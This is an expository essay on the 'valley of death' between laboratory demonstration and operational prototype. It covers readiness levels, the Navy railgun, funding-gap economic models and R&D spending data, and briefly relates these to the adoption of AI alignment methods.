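# The valley of death between laboratory demonstration and operational prototype, in technology and in AI alignment

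## Readiness levels and the origin of the phrase

In science and technology policy, the valley of death is the stretch between a laboratory demonstration of a technology and a prototype that works in real use. Engineers, investors and politicians use the phrase to explain why many technologies that work in the laboratory go no further. They usually blame a shortage of money in the middle stages or the lack of an organization ready to take over the work from the researchers.

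The US Navy's railgun, which fires projectiles with electromagnetic force instead of gunpowder, is one such technology. The Navy had been developing it since 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Lasers, Railgun, and Gun-Launched Guided Projectile* (2021). In January 2008 a laboratory launcher at Dahlgren, Virginia, fired a 3.2-kilogram slug at 2,520 meters per second, about seven times the speed of sound, according to *WNUS Rail Gun*, a page on the naval weapons reference site NavWeaps. The defense news site 19FortyFive reported that the Navy planned to have the gun on a ship by 2016, that the program ran for 15 years and cost $500 million, and that in some tests the barrels degraded after a few dozen shots. Work also stalled on the mount needed to demonstrate the gun on a warship, according to the military news site Task & Purpose. Funding fell from roughly $28 million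 in fiscal 2019 to a request of $9.5 million for fiscal 2021. For fiscal 2022 the Navy requested no money and proposed suspending the work, and the planned test at sea never took place.

Over the same years the Navy took a laser weapon from prototype to operational use. Between 2009 and 2012 it tested a 30-kilowatt prototype against drones, first on land and then on a ship. According to the Congressional Research Service, it installed the laser on the USS Ponce in the Persian Gulf in August 2014 and declared the system operational that December. Both weapons worked in early tests and had the same customer, but only the laser went through the tests between those early ones and operational use. Engineers have a standard scale for describing these intermediate tests.

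### The readiness scale

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) originated at NASA. John Mankins, a former NASA manager who helped create the scale, told its history in *From NASA to Startups*, a Lab to Market Leadership podcast interview. In the late 1960s, NASA's research centers borrowed the idea of a "readiness review" from the teams that launched rockets. In the mid-1970s, after the Apollo program had ended and budgets had collapsed, Stanley Sadin at NASA headquarters turned the idea into a scale with six numbered levels, and later seven. He wanted a common language for rockets, electronics and life support, partly to argue for more money. A decade later, flight project planners began to discuss a separate scale for the late stages. Mankins headed this off by adding levels 8 and 9, so that researchers and flight planners would have to use the same scale. He published the definitions in 1995.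 Around 1997 he briefed the auditors of the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which works for Congress, and they recommended the scale to the Pentagon.

Level 1 means scientists have observed a basic principle, and level 2 means someone has thought of a use for it. At level 8 the finished system has passed its tests, and at level 9 it has worked on real missions. The valley of death lies somewhere in levels 3 to 7. GAO's *TRA Guide* (2020) reprints the Pentagon's definitions of the levels, and Mankins's *Technology Readiness Levels* (1995) estimates roughly what each step costs.

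| Level | Pentagon definition | What engineers test, and where | Cost of getting there (Mankins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Analytical and experimental function and/or characteristic proof of concept | Separate elements, not yet joined together, in a laboratory | Low |
| 4 | Component and/or breadboard validation in a laboratory environment | The basic parts joined in a rough assembly on a bench (a "breadboard") | Low to moderate, probably several times level 3 |
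| 5 | Component and/or breadboard validation in a relevant environment | The parts with fairly realistic supporting equipment, in simulated conditions | Moderate, likely several times level 4 |
| 6 | System/subsystem model or prototype demonstration in a relevant environment | A representative prototype, in a high-fidelity laboratory or simulated operation | A fraction of level 7 on the ground, nearly as much if the test must happen in space |
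| 7 | System prototype demonstrated in an operational environment | A prototype at or near the planned system, in an aircraft, a vehicle or space | A significant fraction of level 8, which is typically the most expensive |

In Mankins's examples, a new solar-cell material reaches level 5 when engineers build it into an array, wire it to power supplies and put it in a vacuum chamber under a simulated sun. A radiator that cools a spacecraft with liquid droplets can reach level 6 only by flying, because nothing on the ground reproduces weightlessness, vacuum and heat together. The small rover on the Mars Pathfinder mission was a level 7 demonstration for later rovers. If each level costs three times as much as the one before, a low reading of "several times", then level 5, which comes before the prototypes, costs nine times as much as level 3.

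The purpose of the tests changes too. Mankins wrote that at levels 6 and 7, the need to assure managers drives the work more than the needs of research do. NASA would normally pay for a level 7 demonstration only if a technology was critical to a mission and relatively risky. A technology without a level 7 test has therefore not necessarily stalled, which makes it harder to count the technologies that have.

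Different people also do the work. Once a technology has reached level 6 and entered product development, GAO considers it past relying on science and technology money, and ordinary systems engineering is supposed to advance it from there. Yet GAO prefers level 7 before product development begins, so a technology at level 6 can be too mature for the research budget and not quite mature enough for the buyer. The US Department of Energy describes levels 4 to 6 as the bridge from scientific research to engineering. In the military, the goal shifts at this point from showing that something is feasible to showing that someone can produce it and that a mission needs it, according to an article in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025). That takes knowledge of manufacturing, cost estimation, procurement rules and operator training, which a research team often lacks. The article also warns that a technology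 can score high on the readiness scale without meeting any funded requirement.

### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase entered American science policy through a congressional study, *Unlocking Our Future*, which the House Science Committee published in 1998. Vernon Ehlers of Michigan, the committee's vice chairman, produced the study (Congressional Record, 1998). He and two or three staff members worked on it for about a year and drew on seven hearings and 350 letters, according to *National Science Policy Report* (1998), a news item from the American Institute of Physics.

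The chapter *The Private Sector's Role in the Scientific Enterprise* describes a gap between basic research, which the federal government pays for, and applied research and development, which industry pays for. The committee wrote that the gap had always existed but was "becoming wider and deeper" because global competition and impatient shareholders pushed companies toward products close to market, while tight federal budgets limited the government to basic science. It added that the gap "has been referred to as" the valley of death, so Ehlers did not coin the phrase.

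The committee that wrote the study advised against public funding for the middle stages, though people who quote the study in support of such funding tend to leave this out. It argued that direct federal funding would take money from basic research and would be too small to fill the gap anyway, and that the market selects technologies better than governments do. The committee instead wanted tax rules that favored investment in small companies, a permanent tax credit for research, and partnerships among universities, states and firms.

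A drawing contributed as much to the idea as the text did. It shows "Basic Research; Invention" on one side, "Applied Research; Innovation" on the other, and the valley between them. Sources differ on its origin. The economist George Ford, in his slides for *A Valley of Death in the Innovation Sequence*, traced it to the 1998 study, while Branscomb and Auerswald (2002), in *Between Invention and Innovation*, credited it to a 2000 work by Ehlers. Their version is labeled "Political picture of the 'gap'", which is fair, since the drawing gives no sums of money or count of technologies.

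Lewis Branscomb, a physicist and former chief scientist of IBM, and Philip Auerswald, an economist, tried to say more exactly where the trouble lay. The US Commerce Department's Advanced Technology Program paid for their study, which rested on three workshops with investors, managers and inventors, a set of interviews, and whatever spending data they could find. They divided the road from research to business into five stages:

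1. basic research;
2. proof of concept, which ends in an invention;
3. early-stage technology development;
4. product development, which ends when the product enters the market;
5. production and marketing.

For Branscomb and Auerswald, the critical gap is early-stage technology development alone. A team enters this stage with proof of principle, having shown in a laboratory that a model of a possible product does what it should. It leaves with "reduction to practice", a working model with fixed specifications, made by processes much like those of a real production line. The inventor can then promise investors a cost and a schedule, and the investors have a business case to judge. Proof of principle corresponds roughly to TRL 3 or 4. Reduction to practice corresponds less closely to a readiness level, because the scale is based on what a prototype has done, while their stages are based on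 what an investor can know.

Gerald Adolph, a consultant at one of the workshops, described the valley as the stage when a company's project has become expensive enough for management to ask what it will get for the money, but is still too early in development for anyone to answer.

Branscomb and Auerswald listed three obstacles, only one of which was money. Few academic scientists, or the agencies that fund them, have a reason to do the long and costly work of making an invention cheap and reliable. Inventors and investors know different things and often do not trust each other. And research money runs out before investment money begins. In early 2001, before venture investment fell sharply, Jeffrey Sohl, who studies private investors, told the workshop that investors had capital but lacked good projects, so the funding gap had become more of an information gap. Branscomb and Auerswald largely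 agreed, and noted that failing to find the right investor looks to an inventor like a shortage of funds. They also disliked the image of a barren valley and proposed instead a "Darwinian sea" crowded with ideas competing to survive.

The corporate managers and venture capitalists they interviewed mostly accepted the stages but objected to arranging them in a straight line. Real projects ran in parallel, looped back to earlier stages, and depended on developments outside any one company. The same objection applies to the readiness levels and to most of what people have built on either scheme.

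### Where the valley lies

Sources disagree about which TRLs the valley spans. NASA's *Crosscutting Capability Demonstrations*, a page on a former technology division, places it at TRL 3 to 6. *Managing Selection and Technology Advancement in NASA's Small Business Innovation Research Program* gives roughly 2 to 6 and finds that funding is scarcest at the validation and prototype stages. AFCEA's *Valley of Death Phase Is Necessary*, an article based on interviews with venture capitalists, puts it at 4 to 7. The UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Bridging the valley of death* describes the valley as running from the laboratory bench to a commercially successful business or product. Mankins thinks the most important step, and one of the hardest, comes earlier, between levels 1 and 2, when someone first sees a use for a principle.

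*What is APFIT* describes a Pentagon program that buys finished technologies from small firms. In it, the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research & Engineering lists four valleys of death: research to laboratory, laboratory to prototype, prototype to product, and product to full-scale deployment. A company that crosses one can still stall in the next.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the writers' customers. NASA missions often reject unproven technology as too risky or too costly to fly, so for NASA the gap ends once a technology has been demonstrated in a relevant environment, at about level 6. A defense supplier with a working prototype can still wait two years for the first money from the ordinary budget process, so for the Pentagon the gap extends well past level 7.

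From here on, the valley of death means the stretch from a laboratory demonstration, at TRL 3 to 4, to an operational prototype, at TRL 7. This definition is close to the Pentagon's "laboratory to prototype" and leaves out turning a proven prototype into a product that sells, where a technology can fail for reasons that have little to do with whether it works.

### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who says a technology died in the valley of death usually means that many technologies stop between laboratory demonstration and operational prototype, that support is scarcer there than before or after, and that some of those that stop were worth continuing. Any of these claims can be true without the next, and they need different evidence.

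To show that many technologies stop in the middle, a researcher would have to follow every one of a group of laboratory demonstrations and compare the losses before level 7 with the losses earlier and later. A collection of famous failures can't show this, because the cases were chosen for having failed. *A Policy Framed Analysis of the Valley of Death* (Ferguson, 2014) starts from the common observation that most university inventions never make money. That observation can't show it either, because the unprofitable inventions include some that worked but that nobody wanted to buy.

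Ford treats the valley as a middle stage in which a worthwhile project is less likely to get funding than in the stages before and after it. Total national spending on each stage is not enough to test this, because fewer projects survive to the later stages and each one costs more. The same sum could be ample at one stage and far too little at another. Participants in Branscomb and Auerswald's workshops said that time, information and people who can judge a project were as scarce as money. Ferguson compared what policymakers said in Congress with research spending from 1998 to 2011 and concluded that their belief in a mid-stage shortage did not fit the figures.

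The claim that some of these technologies deserved to continue is the hardest to establish, and it is the one that would justify intervening. It depends on what would have happened with more support, so the best evidence would come from pairs of similar projects where one got help and the other narrowly missed it. Gordon Daugherty, a venture capitalist whom AFCEA interviewed, sees the losses as healthy because money is short and goes to the good startups, while the mediocre ones fail. He said founders like to blame investors, but lack of funding is only one of many reasons startups fail. He may be right about the companies he sees. But an investor judges a technology by its private value (what it is worth to whoever pays for it), which can be much lower than its social value (what it is worth to everyone).

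For the Navy's railgun, the three claims are not equally well supported. The program certainly stopped between laboratory demonstration and operational prototype. It is harder to say that it stopped for lack of money, since it had received half a billion dollars over 15 years and its barrels still wore out too fast for combat. Whether the Navy should have kept going is still open. Japan has since tested a railgun at sea, National Security Journal reports. The test proves that a ship can fire one but doesn't settle whether the weapon is worth the price.

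All three claims can also be made about alignment methods, the techniques meant to make an AI system behave as its developers and users intend, or to show whether it does. Researchers often try a new method first in a toy demonstration, on a small model or a simplified task far from the systems it is meant for. Those systems belong to the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A method is in production use when a lab applies it in training or running a model that it deploys. On the Pentagon's software version of the readiness scale, most toy demonstrations would sit at about level 3, where developers test separate pieces of code on only partly realistic data. Level 7 calls for a prototype well integrated with working systems, which for an alignment method would mean a trial inside a frontier lab's own training or monitoring software.

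## Why funding would dip in the middle

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow offered an explanation for why private firms spend too little on research. He treated invention as the production of information and argued that a competitive market would produce too little of it.

One reason is risk. Nobody can predict what research will find, and a firm can't insure itself against finding nothing, because an insured inventor would have less reason to succeed. A large company can act as its own insurer by running many small projects, but Arrow considered this only a partial answer. Inventors also can't collect everything their work is worth. If someone discovers that a metal resists heat, every user of the metal benefits, and so does a rival who is prompted to test similar metals. No workable patent law could make them all pay. Finally, information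 costs almost nothing to reuse, so charging for it keeps out some people who could have used it, but the inventor earns nothing if it is free.

A team with a rough prototype faces all these problems, but so does a team doing basic research, and Arrow expected the shortage to be worse for basic research. Its main users are other researchers, so a firm can usually profit from it only by keeping it from them. On this argument, private money should be scarcest at the start and easier to find as a technology nears the market, which doesn't explain why funding would be scarcer in the middle than at the start.

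Arrow's remedy could create a dip in the middle. He concluded that government, or some other body that doesn't work for profit, should pay for research, and he noted that most basic research already took place outside industry. If public money covers basic research but not the stage after it, that next stage is the worst funded.

### Working backward from the market

In 2007 Ford turned this idea into a model with Thomas Koutsky and Lawrence Spiwak, his colleagues at the Phoenix Center, a US policy institute. The Commerce Department paid for the work, and the three published a version in 2009 with a fourth author, Thomas Beard. They objected that the usual explanations of the valley, such as the risk involved and the benefits that leak to other firms, apply at every stage, so they can explain a general shortage of funding but not a dip in the middle.

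Their model has three stages: basic research, a middle stage that establishes whether the idea is technically and economically feasible, and commercial production. An entrepreneur borrows the money for every stage from a single investor. At the end of each stage the project either shows promise and moves on, or fails and ends. The symbols are:

- V, the project's private value, which the entrepreneur receives only if all three stages succeed;
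- I₁, I₂ and I₃, the cost of each stage;
- r₁, r₂ and r₃, the return the investor demands at each stage, so that borrowing I costs I(1 + r);
- P₁, P₂ and P₃, the probability that each stage succeeds.

Ford and his colleagues cite a Department of Energy rule of thumb that venture capitalists want a return of ten times their money within five years, or about 60% a year.

Because all the value comes at the end, the entrepreneur has to think about the last decision first. Suppose stages 1 and 2 have succeeded. Stage 3 costs I₃(1 + r₃) whether or not it works, and it yields V with probability P₃. On average it pays if P₃V is greater than the cost, which means:

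V > I₃(1 + r₃)/P₃

One stage earlier, the entrepreneur has to cover the cost of stage 2 as well. The chance of getting from the start of stage 2 to the market is only P₂P₃, so a dollar spent here needs a bigger prize to justify it than a dollar spent at stage 3:

V > I₃(1 + r₃)/P₃ + I₂(1 + r₂)/(P₂P₃)

Before stage 1, the chance of reaching the market is smaller still, and there is one more cost to cover:

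V > I₃(1 + r₃)/P₃ + I₂(1 + r₂)/(P₂P₃) + I₁(1 + r₁)/(P₁P₂P₃)

Each stage's test includes everything the next stage's test requires, plus something more. A project that passes the first test will therefore pass the later ones, as long as it keeps succeeding.

Some invented figures make this easier to see. To keep the sums simple, every r is zero.

| Stage | Cost | Chance of success | Private value needed to start this stage |
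|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic research | $1 million | 25% | More than $45 million |
| 2. Feasibility | $4 million | 50% | More than $35 million |
| 3. Production | $20 million | 80% | More than $25 million |

Now suppose that stage 2 becomes much riskier for investors, and they demand twice their money back for funding it. The project value needed to start stage 2 rises to $45 million, and the value needed to start stage 1 rises to $55 million. A project worth $50 million, which would have gone ahead before, now never begins. That is a loss, but it isn't a valley of death, because investors foresaw the expensive middle stage and didn't fund the first.

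A dip appears if somebody pays for stage 1 without considering what investors will do next. Private investors wouldn't start a project worth $30 million or $40 million to its owner, but at stage 2 they will take over one worth at least $35 million. If a government agency pays for the basic research in stage 1 of both projects and the research succeeds, investors will continue the $40 million project, but the $30 million project will stop at stage 2.

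Ford and his colleagues call such first-stage spending "noneconomic", but they don't mean it as a criticism. Their main example is government spending. They also mention inventors who run up credit card debt on a hopeless idea, universities that choose research to please donors, and companies whose researchers pursue things the business side doesn't want.

### The simulation

To illustrate the effect, Ford and his colleagues simulated 1,000 potential projects. They drew costs and chances of success at random, with later stages costing more on average (5, 10 and 50 units) and succeeding more often. Each project also had a social value, and its owner could capture a random share of it, averaging roughly a quarter. They did not fit the figures to any real economy.

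The simulation had four versions. In the first, a social planner started every project whose social value covered its expected costs. In the second, profit-seekers considered only private value. In the third, profit-seekers faced an extra risk premium at stage 2. In the fourth, a public funder paid for stage 1 of every project the planner would have started and left the later stages to profit-seekers.

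| Who decides | Projects at stage 1 | Projects at stage 2 | Projects at stage 3 | Innovations | Socially beneficial projects funded at stage 1 | Socially beneficial projects funded at stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social planner | 834 | 164 | 72 | 53 | 100% | 100% |
| Profit-seekers | 342 | 81 | 38 | 27 | 41% | 100% |
| Profit-seekers with a risk premium at stage 2 | 327 | 78 | 36 | 25 | 39% | 100% |
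| Public funder at stage 1, then profit-seekers | 834 | 118 | 52 | 38 | 100% | 72% |

The stage 2 percentages count only projects that succeeded at stage 1. This matters because the number of projects falls steeply even under the planner, who never abandons a worthwhile one, as about four in five fail at basic research. A count of how many technologies drop out after the laboratory doesn't separate these failures from a valley.

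The risk premium, which is close to the usual explanation for the valley, reduced the number of projects started by 15 and the number of innovations by two, but it left no projects stranded. A valley appeared only with the public funder, when profit-seekers took on 118 of the 164 worthwhile projects that came through stage 1 and left the other 46.

Yet the economy with the valley produced more innovations than the one without it, 38 against 27. (The paper's text gives 52 and 38, but those are the table's counts of projects at stage 3.) The public funder started 492 more projects than profit-seekers would have, for 11 more innovations. This is less wasteful than it may sound, because first-stage projects are the cheap ones. Anyone who judged public research by the share of its projects that stall would rate the economy with the valley as worse, even though it did better.

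The public funder in the simulation is also more careful than the word "noneconomic" suggests. It supports only projects whose social value covers the cost of all three stages, but it overlooks that the people who pay for stages 2 and 3 will care about private value. A funder who allowed for this could eliminate the valley by refusing every project that investors would later drop. The same 38 innovations would then come from fewer starts, so the public would save some money but gain no additional technologies.

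Publicly funding stage 2 as well could recover some of the 15 innovations that separate this outcome from the planner's, but not all. Some projects have too little private value to cover even the cost of production, and those would now stop at stage 3. Ford and his colleagues expect a rift wherever public money runs out, so extending that money further will partly move the valley instead of filling it. In later slides, Ford argued that shifting public funds between stages could shrink the valley, but he left open what the best split would be.

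### Investors who can't judge the technology

The argument so far assumes that the investor knows exactly what is for sale. Arrow pointed out why this is unlikely. A buyer can't tell what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then he has no reason to pay. An inventor looking for money after a laboratory demonstration has a version of this problem, because explaining the technology fully enough to convince an investor might give it away.

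Information asymmetry, where one side of a deal knows more than the other, makes outside money expensive. In an example from Ford and his colleagues, investors can see the equipment a company buys but can't check its spending on less tangible things, so they charge extra for the risk that the founder is diverting the money. Hall and Lerner surveyed the evidence in *The Financing of R&D and Innovation* (2010) and concluded that small, new, innovative firms do pay a high price for capital, and that venture capital only partly solves this. They found the evidence for large firms mixed.

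Like the risk premium, expensive funding at stage 2 doesn't create a valley by itself, because investors start fewer projects when they expect it. Ford and his colleagues therefore looked at where investors choose to build their expertise and how public funding might change that choice.

In the model, the three stages lie on a line, with basic research at 0, commercial production at 1, and the middle stage in between. An investor picks one point on the line to specialize in. The farther a project is from that point, the worse the investor can judge it, and the extra return the investor demands grows with the square of the distance. The cheapest point to specialize in is a weighted average of the three stages' positions. Each stage's weight is its cost multiplied by the chance that a project gets that far.

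With the invented figures from before, and the middle stage at 0.5, the weights are 1, 1 and 2.5, and the best point is 0.67. If government pays for all the basic research, the first weight disappears and investors move to 0.86, closer to the market. Their distance from the middle stage roughly doubles, so the extra return they demand there more than quadruples. Public money for basic research would then both send more projects into the middle stage and make private money there more expensive.

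The second effect is less certain. Ford and his colleagues concede that a larger supply of projects at stage 2 might attract investors toward the middle. And if the government pays mainly for research that no investor would have funded, investors have no reason to move.

Few investors specialize in the middle stage, partly because investigating a project costs money they can't recover and often teaches them little that is useful for the next one. A venture capitalist who watches companies closely can typically handle no more than a dozen, so small investments are rarely worth the trouble, and middle-stage investments are often small. Investors at this stage also need both scientific and commercial judgment, and have to pay to acquire each. Branscomb and Auerswald found that successful high-tech innovation clusters in a few regions and industries, and took this as a sign that investors need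 to be near inventors. That fits the idea of distance, although companies also cluster for other reasons, such as hiring.

### If the assumptions fail

Ford and his colleagues claim that a significant valley can't occur without noneconomic spending at stage 1. Their conclusion depends on the assumptions that one investor funds every stage, everyone knows the probabilities, and the value never changes.

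A start-up usually has to find new investors as it grows. *Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) models a company that may have to raise the same sum several times before someone buys it or it fails. All the investors in the model are rational, and there is enough capital for every project worth funding. Even so, a sound company can go bankrupt because each investor expects the next one to stay away. This result depends on the expectation lowering the company's value today, which it does because an acquirer can offer less to a company with no other source of money. Very good companies get funded anyway and weak ones never do, while those in between get funded only when the market is confident.

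A richer investor doesn't necessarily help. Someone with enough cash for two rounds will face the same bad odds at the second round and keep the cash. If a company needs $5 million each period and the discount rate is 10%, only an investor willing to commit $50 million to it would avoid this problem. Giving the company more money at the start protects it, but the investor then gives up the option to stop funding it after a bad result. That option is most valuable for the most novel projects, so Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf expect those to be affected most.

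Private projects can therefore get stuck without government involvement. But this trouble comes and goes with the capital markets and can affect any funding round before a company supports itself, so it doesn't explain a permanent dip in the middle.

There is some evidence on whether companies look ahead as these models require. Chen (2025), in *Financing Risk and Entrepreneurial Activity*, used language models to search 4.1 million news articles for signs that particular start-ups might struggle to raise money later, then used sudden rises in economic uncertainty to estimate how that prospect affects a company. Among US start-ups that had raised money within the past six quarters, a 10-percentage-point rise in the predicted chance of funding trouble reduced patents by 8%, with most of the drop in breakthrough patents. These companies had recently raised cash, so they were apparently responding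 to a later stage, much as the investor in Ford's model does. They also failed more often, which is harder to reconcile with a model where no privately started project runs out of money. But an uncertain economy puts off customers as well as investors, so some of the effect may have little to do with funding.

Parry (2025), in *Start-up Financing, Entry and Innovation*, estimated that about 40% of the US start-ups that first got venture capital between 2005 and 2015 closed while they were still worth continuing, and that half of those would have been acquired or listed on a stock market if they had had more funding. These estimates come from a model fitted to the companies' funding histories, because nobody can observe what a closed company would have done. In the model, founders may hide bad news, so investors pay in installments, and the company has to look for money again before each one.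 The model also implies that, at any time, 12% of the start-ups with money left should already have shut down.

Projects that take a long time need more installments and have more chances to get stuck. Parry estimates that without these obstacles, software and service companies would make up 53% of venture-backed start-ups instead of 61%, with science-based companies taking the difference. This seriously challenges the claim that only noneconomic money can strand good projects. It is weaker evidence of where projects get stuck, because venture-backed companies have already passed a selection that many laboratory demonstrations never reach, and Parry found the UK's worst shortage in the late rounds. In the model, moving 5% of British venture funding from the early rounds to the late ones would raise the number of companies that grow independently by 15%.

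Investors also don't know the odds in advance. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* that investing in a new venture step by step is practically the only way to learn what it is worth. Google looked like a long shot in 1999, with student founders, established competitors and no clear business model.

This matters more than Ford and his colleagues allow. Suppose, in the invented example, that a successful stage 1 will reveal whether the project is worth $80 million or $20 million to its owner, with equal odds. An investor should start it, because the $80 million version would pay well, but should quit if it turns out to be the $20 million version. If the project is worth three times as much to society as to its owner, the $20 million version has a social value of $60 million. That is easily enough to justify finishing it, yet it still stops at stage 2.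 Ordinary uncertainty and benefits that go to others are therefore enough to stop worthwhile projects in the middle, even with no public funder involved. Whether they would produce a visible dip across a whole economy depends on how many other worthwhile projects never start.

Many of the projects that investors drop will deserve to be dropped. Arrow thought research should begin with a wide range of studies and drop the less promising ones as results came in. On that view, good research policy would produce many abandoned technologies.

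The value of a project can also change partway through, since a new technology often has to compete with an old one that is still improving. An investor may be right to start a project and right to stop halfway because the competition got better. Hartley and Medlock model a long-run version of this in *The Valley of Death for New Energy Technologies*. Fossil fuel plants are already paid for, so their owners keep running them as long as the price of energy covers operating costs. That keeps the price too low for a newcomer to recover its investment. In their numerical example, which begins in 2008, the price doesn't cover the full cost of the new technology until almost 88 years later, about six years after the world has stopped using fossil fuels. Somebody has to invest long before then, or there would be nothing to replace fossil fuels.

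Most of that gap comes after the prototype, when companies have to build plants. But an investor who expects it will also hold back at earlier stages. The same is true for any technology whose private value depends on one or a few customers, such as a naval weapon or an alignment method that only a few frontier labs could use.

These explanations differ on where and when projects should stall. Ford and his colleagues expected the valley to vary with the government's role in basic research, and to be milder where investors can reuse what they learn from one project on the next. They note that people generally regard the pharmaceutical industry as free of a valley. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that public money causes the valley, because the US government pays for a great deal of biomedical research. If the need to find new investors is the main cause, projects should stall together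 in years when capital is scarce. If uncertainty alone is enough to cause the valley, worthwhile projects should stall after the first stage even in research that companies fund entirely themselves.

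## What the spending data show

Nobody collects figures on what a country spends at each stage of development, though adding them up would be the obvious way to look for a funding gap. American companies don't have to report what they spend on turning inventions into products, and government surveys sort research spending into other categories. Branscomb and Auerswald therefore pieced together an estimate for 1998, the latest year with reliable data at the time.

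### Between $5 billion and $37 billion

The spending data cover early-stage technology development, the step from a laboratory proof of principle to a working model with a business case. This definition excludes much that an engineer might include. Corporate work counted only if it lay outside a company's main business, since companies readily pay to improve the products they already sell. Military research, apart from grants to small businesses, was excluded because it doesn't aim at a commercial market, so the Navy's railgun and laser would not have counted.

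Branscomb and Auerswald estimated that between $5 billion and $37 billion went to early-stage technology development. That is 2% to 14% of the $266 billion total, which combines national research spending with all investment by venture capitalists and angel investors (wealthy individuals who invest their own money in young companies).

| Funder | Total, $ billion | Low estimate | High estimate | What the low estimate counts | What the high estimate counts |
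|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 149.7 | 1.7 | 16.8 | 15% of the work in big companies' central laboratories | Half of basic research and a third of applied research |
| Angel investors | 20.0 | 1.5 | 10.0 | An extrapolation from Silicon Valley | $500,000 for each of 20,000 technology start-ups |
| Federal government | 72.1 | 1.4 | 7.3 | Three programs aimed at this stage | Parts of all nonmilitary research, including half of most applied research |
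| Venture capital | 16.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Seed money for makers of technology products | Seed money and a small part of the next rounds |
| Universities | 5.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | Support for companies that faculty start | All the applied research and development they pay for |
| State governments | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Part of applied research | All applied research |
| Total | 265.9 | 5.4 | 37.5 | | |

The range is wide because both ends rest on guesses. Companies account for almost half of the range. For the low estimate, Branscomb and Auerswald took the share of research that six companies did in central laboratories and applied it to the 200 biggest spenders. They then assumed that 15% of that work was early-stage, a figure Branscomb based largely on his experience at IBM. For the high estimate, they "arbitrarily" assigned half of corporate basic research to this stage. The consulting firm Booz Allen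 Hamilton interviewed 31 companies for the study and estimated about $13 billion for all companies, which supports the high end, although its figure includes some work on companies' main businesses.

The low figure for angel investors, $1.5 billion, is hard to reproduce. Angels in Silicon Valley invested perhaps $200 million to $300 million a year. If that was 30% of the national total and two-thirds of the money went to technology products, as the study assumes, angels nationwide invested at most $0.7 billion a year in technology products.

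The range is too wide to show whether funding dips at this stage. The study's figures for basic research total about $32 billion. Early-stage development received a sixth as much as basic research on the low estimate and more than basic research on the high one. Branscomb and Auerswald said they weren't testing for a funding gap. That would have required knowing how much money projects at this stage could have used well and what society would have gained from each additional project.

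The researchers were more confident about who paid. In both the low and high estimates, companies, angel investors and the federal government together provide about 85% of the money or more. But each estimate uses either all the low assumptions or all the high ones, and a mixture could look very different. If the high federal figure is right and the low figures are right for everyone else, the federal share rises from about a quarter to nearly two-thirds. The study's summary puts the federal share at roughly 30%, higher than in either estimate. One of the three federal programs in the low estimate was the Advanced Technology Program, which sponsored the study.

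Venture capital provides 8% of the money in the low version and 2% in the high one. Only 4.3% of what venture firms paid out in 1998 was seed money, the earliest kind. Branscomb and Auerswald explained that these firms are in the business of finance, not research. They owe their investors the highest possible return, which they earn by buying into companies cheaply and selling at a high price. Most prefer companies that have completed early-stage development, and as their funds grew, they made larger investments in later stages. Even when a young company receives venture money, it may spend little of it on technology. The online grocer Webvan had reportedly spent $1 billion by February 2001, of which $54 million went to developing technology.

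Scientific American's *How to Unlock Life-Changing Technologies Now Waiting in the Labs* also describes venture firms as preferring safer, later projects, and big corporate laboratories as having largely stopped doing the early work. Yet there was no overall shortage of money. In 2002, venture firms held more than $70 billion in uninvested funds, and several returned money to their investors, while entrepreneurs had trouble raising between $200,000 and $2 million.

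### Totals that rise at every stage

To compare politicians' beliefs with spending, Ferguson searched the Congressional Record from 1991 to November 2013 and found the phrase "valley of death" 118 times. Of these, 84 concerned innovation, all from 2001 or later, and most of the others concerned war. Speakers linked the valley to funding in 61 of the 84 cases, and in 48 they placed the shortage in the middle stages. They used the phrase most in 2009 and 2011, when Congress was debating whether to renew research grants for small businesses. Many of these speakers were arguing for a program, so their agreement on the diagnosis isn't independent evidence for it.

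Ferguson used the National Science Foundation's surveys for 1998 to 2011 to compare the federal money that universities spent on research with the money that companies spent on their own research.

| Annual average, billions of 2005 dollars | Basic research | Applied research | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, federal money | 20.1 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| Companies, own money | 8.6 | 38.1 | 159.6 |
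| Both together | 28.7 | 43.4 | 160.8 |
| University research behind new inventions (Ferguson's estimate) | 4.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

Universities spend 76% of their R&D money on basic research, and companies spend 77% of theirs on development. Each group spends just under a fifth on applied research. A chart of these percentages dips in the middle, like the drawing from Congress. But companies spend nearly eight times as much as universities, so the dip disappears when the chart shows their combined spending in dollars. Together they spend about 50% more on applied research than on basic research, and far more still on development.

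This is a good argument against the drawing, but it is weaker evidence about whether projects in the middle have enough money. If an applied project costs five times as much as a basic one, spending 50% more in total on applied projects pays for fewer than a third as many of them. Whether that is too few depends on how many deserve to continue. A dip in the totals wouldn't prove a shortage either. In the simulation by Ford and his colleagues, the social planner never abandons a worthwhile project, yet at the model's average costs the planner would spend about 4,200 units on the first stage, 1,600 on the second and 3,600 on the third.

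Ferguson then narrowed the university figures to research that had led to inventions. University researchers report about 14,800 inventions a year. He assumed that each came from one average-sized federal grant of about $397,000, for a total of roughly $6 billion. By this measure, companies outspend universities at every stage, by about two to one in basic research and 600 to one in development. He concluded that the gap spans the whole process and has nothing to do with how far a technology has developed.

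But he compared company and university budgets, while the usual claim about the valley is about whether projects get the money they need. Companies could spend a hundred times as much as universities and still neglect good inventions, or spend less and neglect none. Even the gap he found in basic research depends on counting only part of universities' spending, because their full spending on it is more than twice that of companies.

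A more basic problem is that none of the survey's three categories matches the stretch between TRL 3 and TRL 7. Branscomb and Auerswald complained that "applied research" combines original work that might lead to a new technology with the use of existing knowledge to solve a practical problem, and that the two can't be separated. "Development" is broader still. Its definition includes the design of prototypes, so much of the work from TRL 4 to TRL 7 probably falls in this category, the largest of the three, along with improvements to products that companies already sell. A shortage of several billion dollars for new prototypes would hardly be visible in a total of $161 billion. Branscomb and Auerswald included no corporate development spending even in their high estimate, so they and Ferguson were partly looking for the valley in different spending categories. Ferguson acknowledged that he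 had no data linking spending directly to a technology's stage of development.

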